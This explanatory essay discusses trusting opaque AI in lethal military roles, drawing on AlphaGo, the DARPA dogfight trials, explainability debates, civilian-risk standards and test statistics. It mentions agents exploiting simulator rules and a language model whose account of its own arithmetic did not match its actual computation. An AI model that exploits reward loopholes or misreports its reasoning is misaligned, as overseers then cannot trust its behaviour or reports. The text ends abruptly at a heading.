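# Trusting AI systems that their designers do not fully understand with lethal military missions

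## What it means to trust an AI system with a lethal mission

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide munitions and, in recent tests, fly combat aircraft. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Decision-support systems recommend targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. Many newer systems of both kinds learn their tasks through training rather than follow written instructions, and some outperform people at a task even though nobody, including the designers, can say why they gave a particular output. This is called opacity, and it means that commanders must decide whether to rely on a system when no one can inspect how it reached its output.

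The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board, a placement that strong players avoid. Thomas Simpson (2024), in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, collects the reactions of the experts who were watching. One commentator called the move unthinkable. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, recalled his first thought: "It's just bad; we don't know why". AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui saw only later that the move had tied together all the stones already on the board, and later commentary treated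 it as the move that won the game.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that Lee's move 78, which helped him win game four, was just as improbable, at 1 in 10,000.

Four years later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a test closer to war, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams trained programs, or agents, to fly a simulated F-16 in close one-against-one combat. The winning agent, from a small Maryland company, Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. He had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the agent, but never fired a shot. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) attributes the result to very accurate gun attacks, with quick kills as the two aircraft first met head-on. The Center for Public Integrity's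 *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020) explains that pilots in training must normally keep 500 feet apart and may not face off directly, partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range is liable to fly into the debris. Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 5–0 score. An agent that wins only 55 per cent of such fights would still sweep five of them about once in twenty attempts, but Heron's agent had also scored 213 kills against 16 losses in fights with other programs. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) also reports that Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent beat a weapons-course graduate by the same score. The simulated setting is a better reason to doubt the result. The simulation fed each agent the exact position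 and speed of its opponent, without the noise of real sensors, while the pilot flew in a virtual-reality headset. In the rules as Pope and colleagues describe them, an aircraft lost by taking too much gun damage or by sinking below 1,000 feet, and a mid-air collision is not listed as a way to lose. Flying straight at the enemy is therefore a much better tactic in the simulation than in reality. DARPA's commentator, quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), confined his praise to "this limited area" and "this specific scenario".

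### How training produces skill that nobody wrote down

Programmers can write a fighting program by hand, and some did for the trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the trials, supplied practice opponents that followed a script. A rule in such a script might make the aircraft brake hard when an enemy closes in from behind, so that the enemy overshoots. If the aircraft brakes, the program's author can point to the line of code that caused it.

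A neural network consists of many simple arithmetical units with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, on the links between them. It takes in data and outputs a label or a command. Training begins with weights that produce nearly useless outputs and repeatedly changes them in small steps towards values that score better on a measure the designers choose. For a network that recognises objects, the designers supply images that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the network's label and the right one. For a combat agent, they use reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns a new situation and a reward or penalty, and the algorithm favours actions that lead to a higher total reward. Engineers call the resulting map from situations to actions a policy.

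Lockheed Martin's agent shows the process in detail. Fifty times per simulated second it took in figures on both aircraft and issued settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulation counted damage whenever the opponent sat inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

so that an opponent at 500 feet took damage at a rate of 1, at 1,750 feet at a rate of 0.5, and at 3,000 feet none at all. A beginner almost never gets into that position, so the engineers added intermediate rewards that drew on expert knowledge of dogfighting. They then trained the agent to find the policy π with the highest expected value of

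Σₜ [ rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, H measures how random the policy's choice of action is in situation sₜ, and α is the weight given to H. The H term keeps the agent trying actions that it might otherwise drop too early. The added rewards steer the agent towards useful positions, but neither formula specifies a sequence of manoeuvres.

AlphaGo learned in a similar way. One of its networks proposed moves and another predicted the winner. The program learned first from thousands of expert games, then from thousands more against different versions of itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played itself 4.9 million times and beat the original 100–0. Practice on this scale uncovers good moves that people had long dismissed. Simpson adds that AlphaGo's play can also seem strange because its designers scored it only on winning, regardless of the margin.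 It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one, which many people would not do. This design choice is harmless in Go, but in war the choice of what to score could decide who lives.

The designers of such a system can therefore describe its data, its rewards, the layout of its network and even the value of every weight. They cannot read the reason for a particular output from these, because no single weight holds a tactic and each output depends on very many weights. Lockheed Martin's networks each had a hidden layer of 12,288 units. Schraagen (2024), in the introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, considers deep networks with tens of millions of parameters inherently incomprehensible to people, which is a little too absolute because opacity comes in degrees. For example, Lockheed Martin's agent had one network that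 selected among three specialised policies, so an engineer could at least record which policy was controlling the aircraft at a given moment, but not why the network had selected it.

Unexpected behaviour is normal with this method. The Georgia Tech Research Institute team, which came sixth in the trials, interviewed fighter pilots and turned their advice into rewards, but its agent still learned behaviour that the researchers had not taught it (GTRI, 2020). The researchers were pleased with the result. However, DeMay and colleagues warn that hand-made rewards often encourage behaviour that nobody intended, so the same training can also produce unwelcome surprises.

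Simpson calls the welcome kind of unpredictability "unpredictable brilliance". AlphaGo's Move 37 was brilliant because it proved decisive, and unpredictable because almost no human would have chosen it and the experts in the room could not see its value even after it was played. Simpson expects the same of military decision-support systems, and describes one that recommends sending a tank into streets where doctrine would send infantry on foot. The system may have good reasons, such as intelligence that no enemy infantry are nearby, but the commander may not have access to them. She may give up a decisive advantage by refusing, but if she accepts and the system is wrong, the crew may die. He argues that she cannot know beforehand whether the system is right, and that this shifts blame away from her. His examples come from games and simulations, which have fixed rules and a clear score. War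 has neither, so brilliance may be rarer there and harder to tell from error.

### Three kinds of system

The word "AI" covers machines with little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and three kinds of system need to be considered separately.

The narrowest such system is a munition that recognises targets in images. In an emergency, the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using a network that its makers trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. People have already chosen the area, the time and the type of target; the munition identifies an object in view that matches that type and steers into it. The main worry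 is that it will misidentify a target. Wood and colleagues point out that 800,000 frames, played as video, would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside a vehicle. The comparison is rough, because a network can learn more from well-chosen still images than from continuous film.

A combat agent trained in simulation decides much more: how to manoeuvre, when to close in and, if its operators allow it, when to fire. Such agents have now flown real aircraft. According to Johns Hopkins APL, an AI-piloted F-16 carried the Secretary of the US Air Force in May 2024. The German company Helsing has since given its Centaur software control of a Gripen E fighter in a mock fight against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. Neither flight involved killing anyone. The worry is that such an agent has learned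 the quirks of its simulator along with the skill.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually built on a large language model, which is a network trained on huge amounts of text. In a targeting process, it would be part of a decision-support system. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise language models for writing briefings, drafting reports and producing explanations for analysts. Such a model formally makes no lethal decisions, but it can determine which facts reach the officer, in what order and with what emphasis. It can also write a fluent justification for a recommendation, but the same opaque network generates that justification, which may not match what produced the recommendation. Some decision-support systems work differently. Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to rank people as possible targets, is essentially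 a database that gives each person a risk score, according to Wood and colleagues.

### Trust, supervision and the law of war

To trust a system is to rely on it when failure would have serious consequences and nobody can fully check its decision beforehand. A commander who gives an AI system a lethal mission trusts it in this sense, because the commander chooses whether to use it and lives depend on the result. Nobody had to trust AlphaGo this way. As Simpson observes, the person who placed its stones on the board had no say in the moves, and little depended on the outcome.

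Warranted trust is trust that the available evidence justifies, and it can differ from the trust that people feel. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the trials aimed to earn the respect of fighter pilots. A 5–0 win on a public broadcast may well earn that respect, but trust is warranted only in fights that resemble the simulated ones.

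The evidence usually concerns reliability, the probability that a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. A reliability figure means very little without the task and the conditions. A network that correctly identifies tanks in 99 of 100 clear daytime images may do far worse at dusk, or when a crew has covered its tank with branches.

An engagement is one use of force against one target. It is a wrongful engagement if the person or object should not have been attacked, whether or not anyone is to blame.

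Human supervision of engagements comes in three forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can watch the system and stop it. With a human off the loop, nobody does either. Official usage is looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon counts as "in the loop" if it attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator who selects a column of vehicles can therefore be in the loop without having approved a strike on any particular vehicle.

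Whatever the form of supervision, the law of war places three duties on those who plan and carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

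The simulated dogfights tested none of these duties. They involved only two aircraft, both lawful targets, so the agent never encountered an airliner. An agent can excel at what its designers scored without ever being tested on what the law requires.

An armed force that owns such a system has to decide whether to authorise it for a particular mission, and on what evidence. Once the system has fought, commanders need to know what its past conduct shows about its fitness for the next mission, where the enemy, the terrain and perhaps the software will be different. A further question is who is accountable if the system kills someone it should not have.

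## Whether proven results can replace understanding

An armed force that cannot find out why a system produces an output can still measure how often its outputs are right. Philosophers, lawyers and officers disagree about whether a good enough record justifies trusting the system with a lethal mission. Some demand an explanation, some accept results, and some want to know how the system will act in situations it has never encountered. Others object to killing by machine however good the record is.

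### The demand for an explanation

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants to rule out autonomous weapons if their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapons' effects. The US Department of Defense requires its AI to be "traceable", which means that the relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and auditors must be able to examine its data sources and design.

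The case for requiring that a system be understood starts from the law. A commander must judge whether an attack would satisfy distinction and proportionality, and she can do so only if she can predict what the weapon will do. Nobody knows which features of a scene determine an opaque system's output, so she cannot predict what it will do when the scene changes.

Commanders must also justify their decisions afterwards to their superiors, politicians and the public, as Nicholas Carroll pointed out in 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence website. He describes a soldier whose targeting system flags a building with high confidence. The soldier does not know whether the system picked up a pattern of foot traffic or of infrared signatures, so he can neither check the output nor defend it.

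People can sometimes predict when a weapon will work without being able to explain how it works, which this case overlooks. The user of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radio signals of radar stations and jammers, must know when it will work and when it will not, but doesn't need to know how its circuits process the signal. Defenders of the requirement can answer that such a missile reacts to one known thing, whereas nobody can list everything a neural network reacts to. If a network has learned to recognise tanks from pictures in which they nearly always stood beside trees, it will pass any test that uses similar pictures, but will flag a bus parked at the edge of a wood as a tank. Someone who knew why the network gave its answers would have foreseen this error, but a tester who thought of photographing buses beside trees would also have caught it.

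It is also unclear how much understanding would be enough. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether a commander needs to know how each node of a system connects to the others, and notes that armed forces have no clear guidelines on this. The US principle does not settle the question either, since an "appropriate" understanding could come from a short course or an engineering degree.

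### The case for judging by results

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues against making explanations a condition of use. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as ship-defence guns that react mainly to the speed and heading of an incoming object. Some opaque systems have little opportunity to hit the wrong target, and Wood counts the dogfighting agents among them. If a weapon is unsupervised during its mission, nobody is there to read an explanation. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which a target might appear, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

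A poor explanation can do harm when a person supervises the weapon. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marked the areas that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, the other those for a transverse flute, and the two maps looked almost the same. An officer who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring, although it showed almost nothing about why the network scored one label higher than the other. Fuller explanations take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also fears that armed forces will treat any explanation as a formality.

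He accepts that explanations help engineers find faults, and he would not let a commander rely on a success rate alone. He wants a supervisor who knows the particular system well enough to predict it, as a handler knows a dog. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to miss a target rather than hit a civilian. His argument is much weaker for a force that does neither.

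*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London 2019) defends a similar view of medicine. Earlier researchers had required medical programs to justify their recommendations from causal knowledge and the principles of the field. London answers that doctors often lack this knowledge too. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. If the most accurate program is also the most opaque, insisting on an explanation could lead to avoidable deaths. London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods.

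The comparison with medicine is weakened by several differences. A drug trial recruits patients like those who will later take the drug, and most illnesses do not adapt to it, whereas an enemy changes tactics to defeat a weapon. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks notes that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and he expects enemies to look hard for such tricks. Patients also usually agree to a treatment and hope to benefit from it, while civilians near a target have not agreed to anything. Even within medicine, Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, though not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

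Someone who thinks proven results are enough can respond by narrowing the mission. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability limits how, when and where a force may use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. London's argument then applies to missions that resemble a medical trial because the kind of target is fixed and the enemy has little chance to adapt. It fits a missile-defence battery at sea much better than a drone over a city.

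### Why reliability depends on the goal

Results can justify a mission only if they measure what matters for that mission. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks and 900 are civilian. System A attacks 95 tanks and 45 civilian vehicles, while System B attacks 52 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles. Each makes 50 mistakes, so each classifies 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly. But A attacks more than twenty times as many civilian vehicles as B, and a commander who has to stop an armoured assault may still be tempted to use it because it attacks more tanks.

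Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, explains why a single score misleads. He draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word "trust" partly for performance (being capable and reliable) and partly for morals (being sincere and ethical). A weapon may hit enemy vehicles very reliably without taking account of the civilians beside them. Another may hit fewer vehicles but be more ethical, because its designers made it hold fire near civilians. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a unit at war with another army may trust the same drone for the same qualities. A reliability figure therefore needs a stated goal, and for a weapon that goal has to cover when it should not attack.

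### Trust in situations that nobody has tested

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) ask what soldiers need to trust an autonomous weapon that fights beside them. Trust in a rifle or a truck rests on knowing what it will do. Trust between soldiers is deeper because it rests on knowing the values, beliefs and dispositions that explain why a comrade acts. Soldiers need this deeper trust because training cannot cover every situation in a war. A soldier who has never searched a school with her comrade still expects him not to shoot the children, because she knows what he cares about.

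Autonomous weapons fit neither case because they are too unpredictable in changing conditions for soldiers to treat as equipment, and they have no human beliefs or desires for soldiers to understand. In slides on the same subject, Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

A high success rate in trials cannot replace an understanding of the system, because it holds only for the conditions tested. A score of 99 per cent in the desert is poor evidence of how the system will perform in a city full of delivery vans and school buses. The system may also fail to detect that its surroundings have changed. Danks told Increment that developers are good at building systems that work reliably in a particular context, but not necessarily at building ones that recognise which context they are in. The interview predates today's frontier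 models, which may do better, but an armed force would need evidence that they do.

Wood (2024) answers with an example from a United Nations research report, a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what it will find, but the same is true of a soldier who goes into the tunnels. He argues that people need to be able to predict how the drone will react to a given situation, and that varied testing can improve such predictions even when the system is opaque. This is a good answer for situations that testers have thought of. In other situations, soldiers can fall back on what they know about people, but the drone's supervisor has nothing comparable.

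Roff and Danks leave open the possibility of trust. They suggest specialist handlers, training alongside the whole unit (in boot camp or on low-stakes missions), and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone involved understands them. They suspect that armed forces may need all three. These changes would give soldiers longer and more varied experience of the system's behaviour. It is less clear that this would teach them why the system acts as it does, and after months with it they may believe they understand it when they have only become used to it.

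### Killing without moral reasons

Better evidence could in principle satisfy everyone discussed so far, but it would not satisfy the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that only a person may make the decision to kill. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because it cannot be reduced to a list of rules that a programmer could write down. They also argue that even if a machine always chose the same target as a conscientious person, it would not do so for a moral reason. They compare the machine to a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Many people would object to sending him even if he killed only lawful targets.

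Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Robots and Respect* (2016) builds on an essay by Thomas Nagel, who held that even violence must treat its victim as a person and express an attitude towards him. Sparrow concedes that the theory behind this objection is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still considers it strong enough to support a ban.

An obvious difficulty with this objection is that no weapon has moral reasons. When an artillery shell kills someone, the gunner's reasons are enough. The objectors can answer that the gunner chose the target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own, so nobody may have had a reason to kill the particular person who died. This makes their objection strong against a system that picks individuals out of a crowd, but weak against one that attacks warships in an area where a commander knows there are only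 enemy warships. Wood (2024) adds that many missile-defence systems can already shoot down crewed aircraft without human oversight, and that critics of autonomous weapons rarely complain about them, though perhaps only because they mind defensive weapons less.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if a weapon reliably obeyed the laws of war, there would be strong moral reasons to use it, partly because fewer young soldiers would carry the psychological and moral burden of killing. If the weapon also killed fewer civilians, banning it because it acts without moral reasons would lead to civilian deaths that using it would have prevented. It is hard to see why those civilians should die so that the decision to kill someone else is made for better reasons. Acting without moral reasons may be a real fault in a weapon, but how much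 it matters has to depend on how many people the alternative would kill.

### A standard based on the risk to civilians

If results are to count, an armed force needs to know how good they must be. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, propose a standard. Let r₁ be the risk of unjust death that the enemy country's non-combatants face from a force made up only of people, and r₂ the risk they face from a force that includes autonomous weapons. The force may use the weapons only if

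r₂ < r₁

and only if r₂ is also as low as technology allows. Both conditions are necessary, and Simpson and Müller do not claim that they are sufficient.

The non-combatants have not agreed to this risk, so the standard has to be one they could accept. Simpson and Müller compare them to villagers in a valley that often floods. A dam creates a new danger, because it might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

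A policy can lower the average risk and still be unfair. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives but puts a minority in greater danger for the benefit of others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can avoid this fault. If the weapons pose less risk to the enemy's civilians than human soldiers do, both those civilians and the force's own soldiers are safer. The soldiers benefit more, but neither group is put at greater risk.

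A hypothetical case shows how the standard works. An army has to capture a town of 10,000 civilians. It can send either soldiers alone or autonomous weapons with some soldiers behind them. The weapons have a fast setting and a cautious setting, in which they hold fire whenever civilians may be near.

| Force | Own soldiers killed | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total | Risk per civilian |
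|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 60 | 200 | 20 | 280 | 0.20% |
| Weapons, fast setting | 5 | 190 | 30 | 225 | 0.30% |
| Weapons, cautious setting | 30 | 190 | 12 | 232 | 0.12% |

The fast setting saves 55 lives compared with soldiers alone, and anyone who counted only total deaths would choose it. It also kills ten more civilians, so r₂ is higher than r₁ and the standard forbids it. The cautious setting is permissible, although seven more people die in total than on the fast setting. A setting that killed 16 civilians would be safer than sending soldiers alone, but the army could not use it while the cautious setting was available.

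The case also shows two gaps in the standard. The army loses 25 more of its own soldiers with the cautious setting than with the fast one. Simpson and Müller reject tactics that protect soldiers by raising the risk to civilians, but they do not say how many soldiers an army must lose to lower that risk further. They also require r₂ to be as low as is technologically feasible in one place, but in another they want the gap between r₂ and r₁ to be as great as is "reasonably possible". These two wordings could require different settings if a still more cautious setting would save one more civilian but lose 40 more soldiers.

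The average can also hide unfair differences in risk among civilians. Suppose the cautious setting tends to mistake farmers' pick-up trucks for armed ones, and 5 of its 12 civilian victims come from the town's 500 farmers. The farmers' risk has risen from 0.2 to 1 per cent while everyone else's has fallen, which is what made Lenman's second policy objectionable. An army that takes the standard seriously would have to estimate r₂ separately for the groups the weapon is most likely to confuse with fighters.

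Finally, the comparison assumes that the war would happen anyway. If cheap and safe attacks make a government more willing to start a war, many civilians should compare r₂ with the risk they faced in peacetime. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but do not resolve it.

### The comparison with human soldiers

The standard needs a value for r₁. People often defend opaque weapons by arguing that armies already deploy soldiers whose minds nobody can read, and that these soldiers make terrible mistakes.

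The mistakes are well documented. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood blames poor cooperation between people and machine, including too much confidence in the ship's combat system, and doubts that a more explainable system would have prevented the disaster. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment attributed 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth admitted to mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

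These figures refute the idea that a weapon must be perfect before anyone may use it, but r₁ can't be calculated from them. The friendly-fire share was so high partly because Iraqi forces killed few Americans, and it doesn't measure how often a soldier who fires hits the wrong person. Calculating that rate requires the number of engagements and a reliable count of the wrongful ones, and armed forces rarely publish either. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether r₂ will be higher or lower than r₁. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects it to be lower, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects it to be higher.

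Soldiers and software also fail in different ways. A soldier who mistakes farm tools for rifles does so in one place, while a network with the same fault will repeat the mistake in every drone that carries it until somebody notices. Engineers can then correct all the drones with one update. Soldiers can also answer questions about what they saw and refuse an order they think is criminal. The comparison shows that opacity alone should not disqualify a weapon, but the same low error rate is not equally good evidence of how a soldier and a network will perform on the next mission.

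### What researchers can learn about a single decision

Much of this disagreement would disappear if researchers could read the reasons for an output directly from a network, which is what interpretability research aims to make possible. One common method is to train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of the opaque one, and then inspect the simple model. As Marijan explains, the result is only an approximation, and some scholars dismiss it as an "ersatz understanding". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations can still make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Carroll would like a targeting system that labels a vehicle "hostile with 95% confidence" to list the features behind the label, such as movement, radio emissions and recent locations. An officer could compare this list with other intelligence, but could not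 tell from the list alone whether it was complete.

More recent methods look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal patterns that stood for Texas, and when they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and observed the effect. The same study supports the doubts about explanations that a model writes itself. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but the researchers found that it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

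The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Analysing a short prompt took a person several hours. Applied to a targeting system, such methods might show that a particular feature, such as the shape of a gun barrel, contributed to a decision to attack. They could not rule out other causes or show that the system would decide the same way about the next vehicle. Engineers can use them to find faults before a mission, and investigators can use them after a wrongful engagement, but an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike does not have time to use them.

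## What testing can show before a system is used

Nobody can yet inspect a neural network and determine why it made a decision, so most of the evidence about a weapon that contains one has to come from testing. Engineers had more evidence about older weapons. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that designers can prove some properties of traditional systems, whereas AI systems are "opaque, empirical, and unpredictable".

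Suppose a ship-defence gun is programmed to fire at anything that approaches faster than 200 metres per second. A tester can try it at 199 and 201, then read the program to confirm that it treats every higher speed the same way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary testing depends on shortcuts like this. Testers sort the possible inputs into classes and try one or two examples from each. With a trained network, they cannot be sure that it will treat all members of a class the same way. The network may give different labels to two photographs of a lorry that look identical to a person.

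### The stages of testing

Testing usually begins with stored data. The developers keep some of the images they collected out of training, then count how many of them the network labels correctly. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list further questions that a tester should ask. Does the accuracy hold for each sub-group of inputs? Does the system give the same answer when given the same input twice? How much does the answer change after a small change to the input? Does performance fall gradually or suddenly near the edge of what the designers planned for?

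Testers can cheaply measure a network's accuracy on stored images, but the results apply only to images like those in the collection. A network that has learned to associate tanks with trees can still pass if the tanks in the collection appear among trees. Stored images also stay the same when the network mislabels one, whereas a drone that turns towards the wrong vehicle sees a different scene from then on, and one mistake can lead to another.

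A simulation reacts to what the system does. It can also run millions of encounters, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, and repeat any of them exactly. But it includes only the vehicles, weather and civilian behaviour that its developers thought to model, and the simulated sensors fail only in ways they programmed. If the system also trained in that simulator, any habits it learned that work only there will look like skill in the test.

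Live trials use real sensors and a real airframe in real weather. They are expensive, so there are few of them, and they take place on ranges where the testers know what every object is. Safety rules keep out the people the weapon must avoid hitting, so testers use dummies or heated panels to check whether a drone holds its fire, and a network may react differently to a dummy than to a person. Colleagues who follow a test plan play the opposing side.

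US policy requires operational tests for autonomous weapons, in which ordinary troops use the system. These tests can reveal faults in how people and software work together. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller whose AI assistant makes recommendations that she cannot understand in the time available. She may start to ignore them or accept them without understanding, and a test by the assistant's own engineers would probably reveal neither habit. But operational tests can miss such habits too, because troops on an exercise know that nobody will die, and the exercise may end before they grow careless.

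The software may also change after the test. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between military hardware, which governments buy over decades, and the software and AI models in it, which have to change within days or hours. When a trial exposes a fault in a conventional program, an engineer can correct the faulty lines and often show that the rest of the program does not depend on them. Engineers usually fix a neural network by training it further, which may change a great many weights at once and can break something that used to work. The results of earlier trials may therefore not apply to the retrained network.

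### From simulated to real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which included the AlphaDogfight Trials, offers a rare public record of AI agents moving from a simulator to an aircraft. In December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, its agents began flying the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. They used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA reported in 2023 that there had been no major problems, though the aircraft had behaved differently from the simulation in some ways.

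According to DARPA, the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres, then in offensive ones, and finally nose to nose, when the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA did not publish who won. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A, but DARPA says they never had to take over during the dogfights.

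The programme showed that an agent can use flying skills learned in a simulator to fly a real aircraft, and can follow the safety rules of human training, which the simulated dogfights had not enforced. This took engineers close to three years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, and covered one type of aircraft and one opponent at a time. Neither the simulated dogfights nor the real flights tested how the agent would choose its targets.

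### How much a clean record proves

A simple calculation shows how far a test without failures can support a claim about reliability. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that the conditions stay the same. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 10 per cent, the system would have only a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 clean trials. A run of 30 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance:

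(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. When p is small, it is about 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Clean trials (n) | 95% upper limit | Short cut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
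| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. The limit means only that, if the rate were any higher, a test would produce so few failures less than once in twenty attempts. For the X-62A, 21 flights of one unchanged version without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 13 per cent, and the engineers were changing the software throughout.

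Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often a force will use the system. In 5,000 engagements, that rate would mean about 50 failures, while a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about five. Testers need to count missed targets and wrongful engagements separately.

A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, compared with 299 for a plan that allows none. Testers have to fix the number of trials beforehand, because a team that can stop whenever the results look good will sometimes pass a bad system by luck. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, the count should restart at zero. At 50 live trials a week, 299 trials take six weeks, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage by then.

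Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems must guarantee a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, and considers this impossible with today's AI components. Testing alone could hardly confirm such a rate. By a common rule of thumb, it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine. Engineers who meet such targets therefore also have to argue from the system's design, and they can't make much of that argument when the system relies on an opaque neural network.

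### Why the enemy looks for untested conditions

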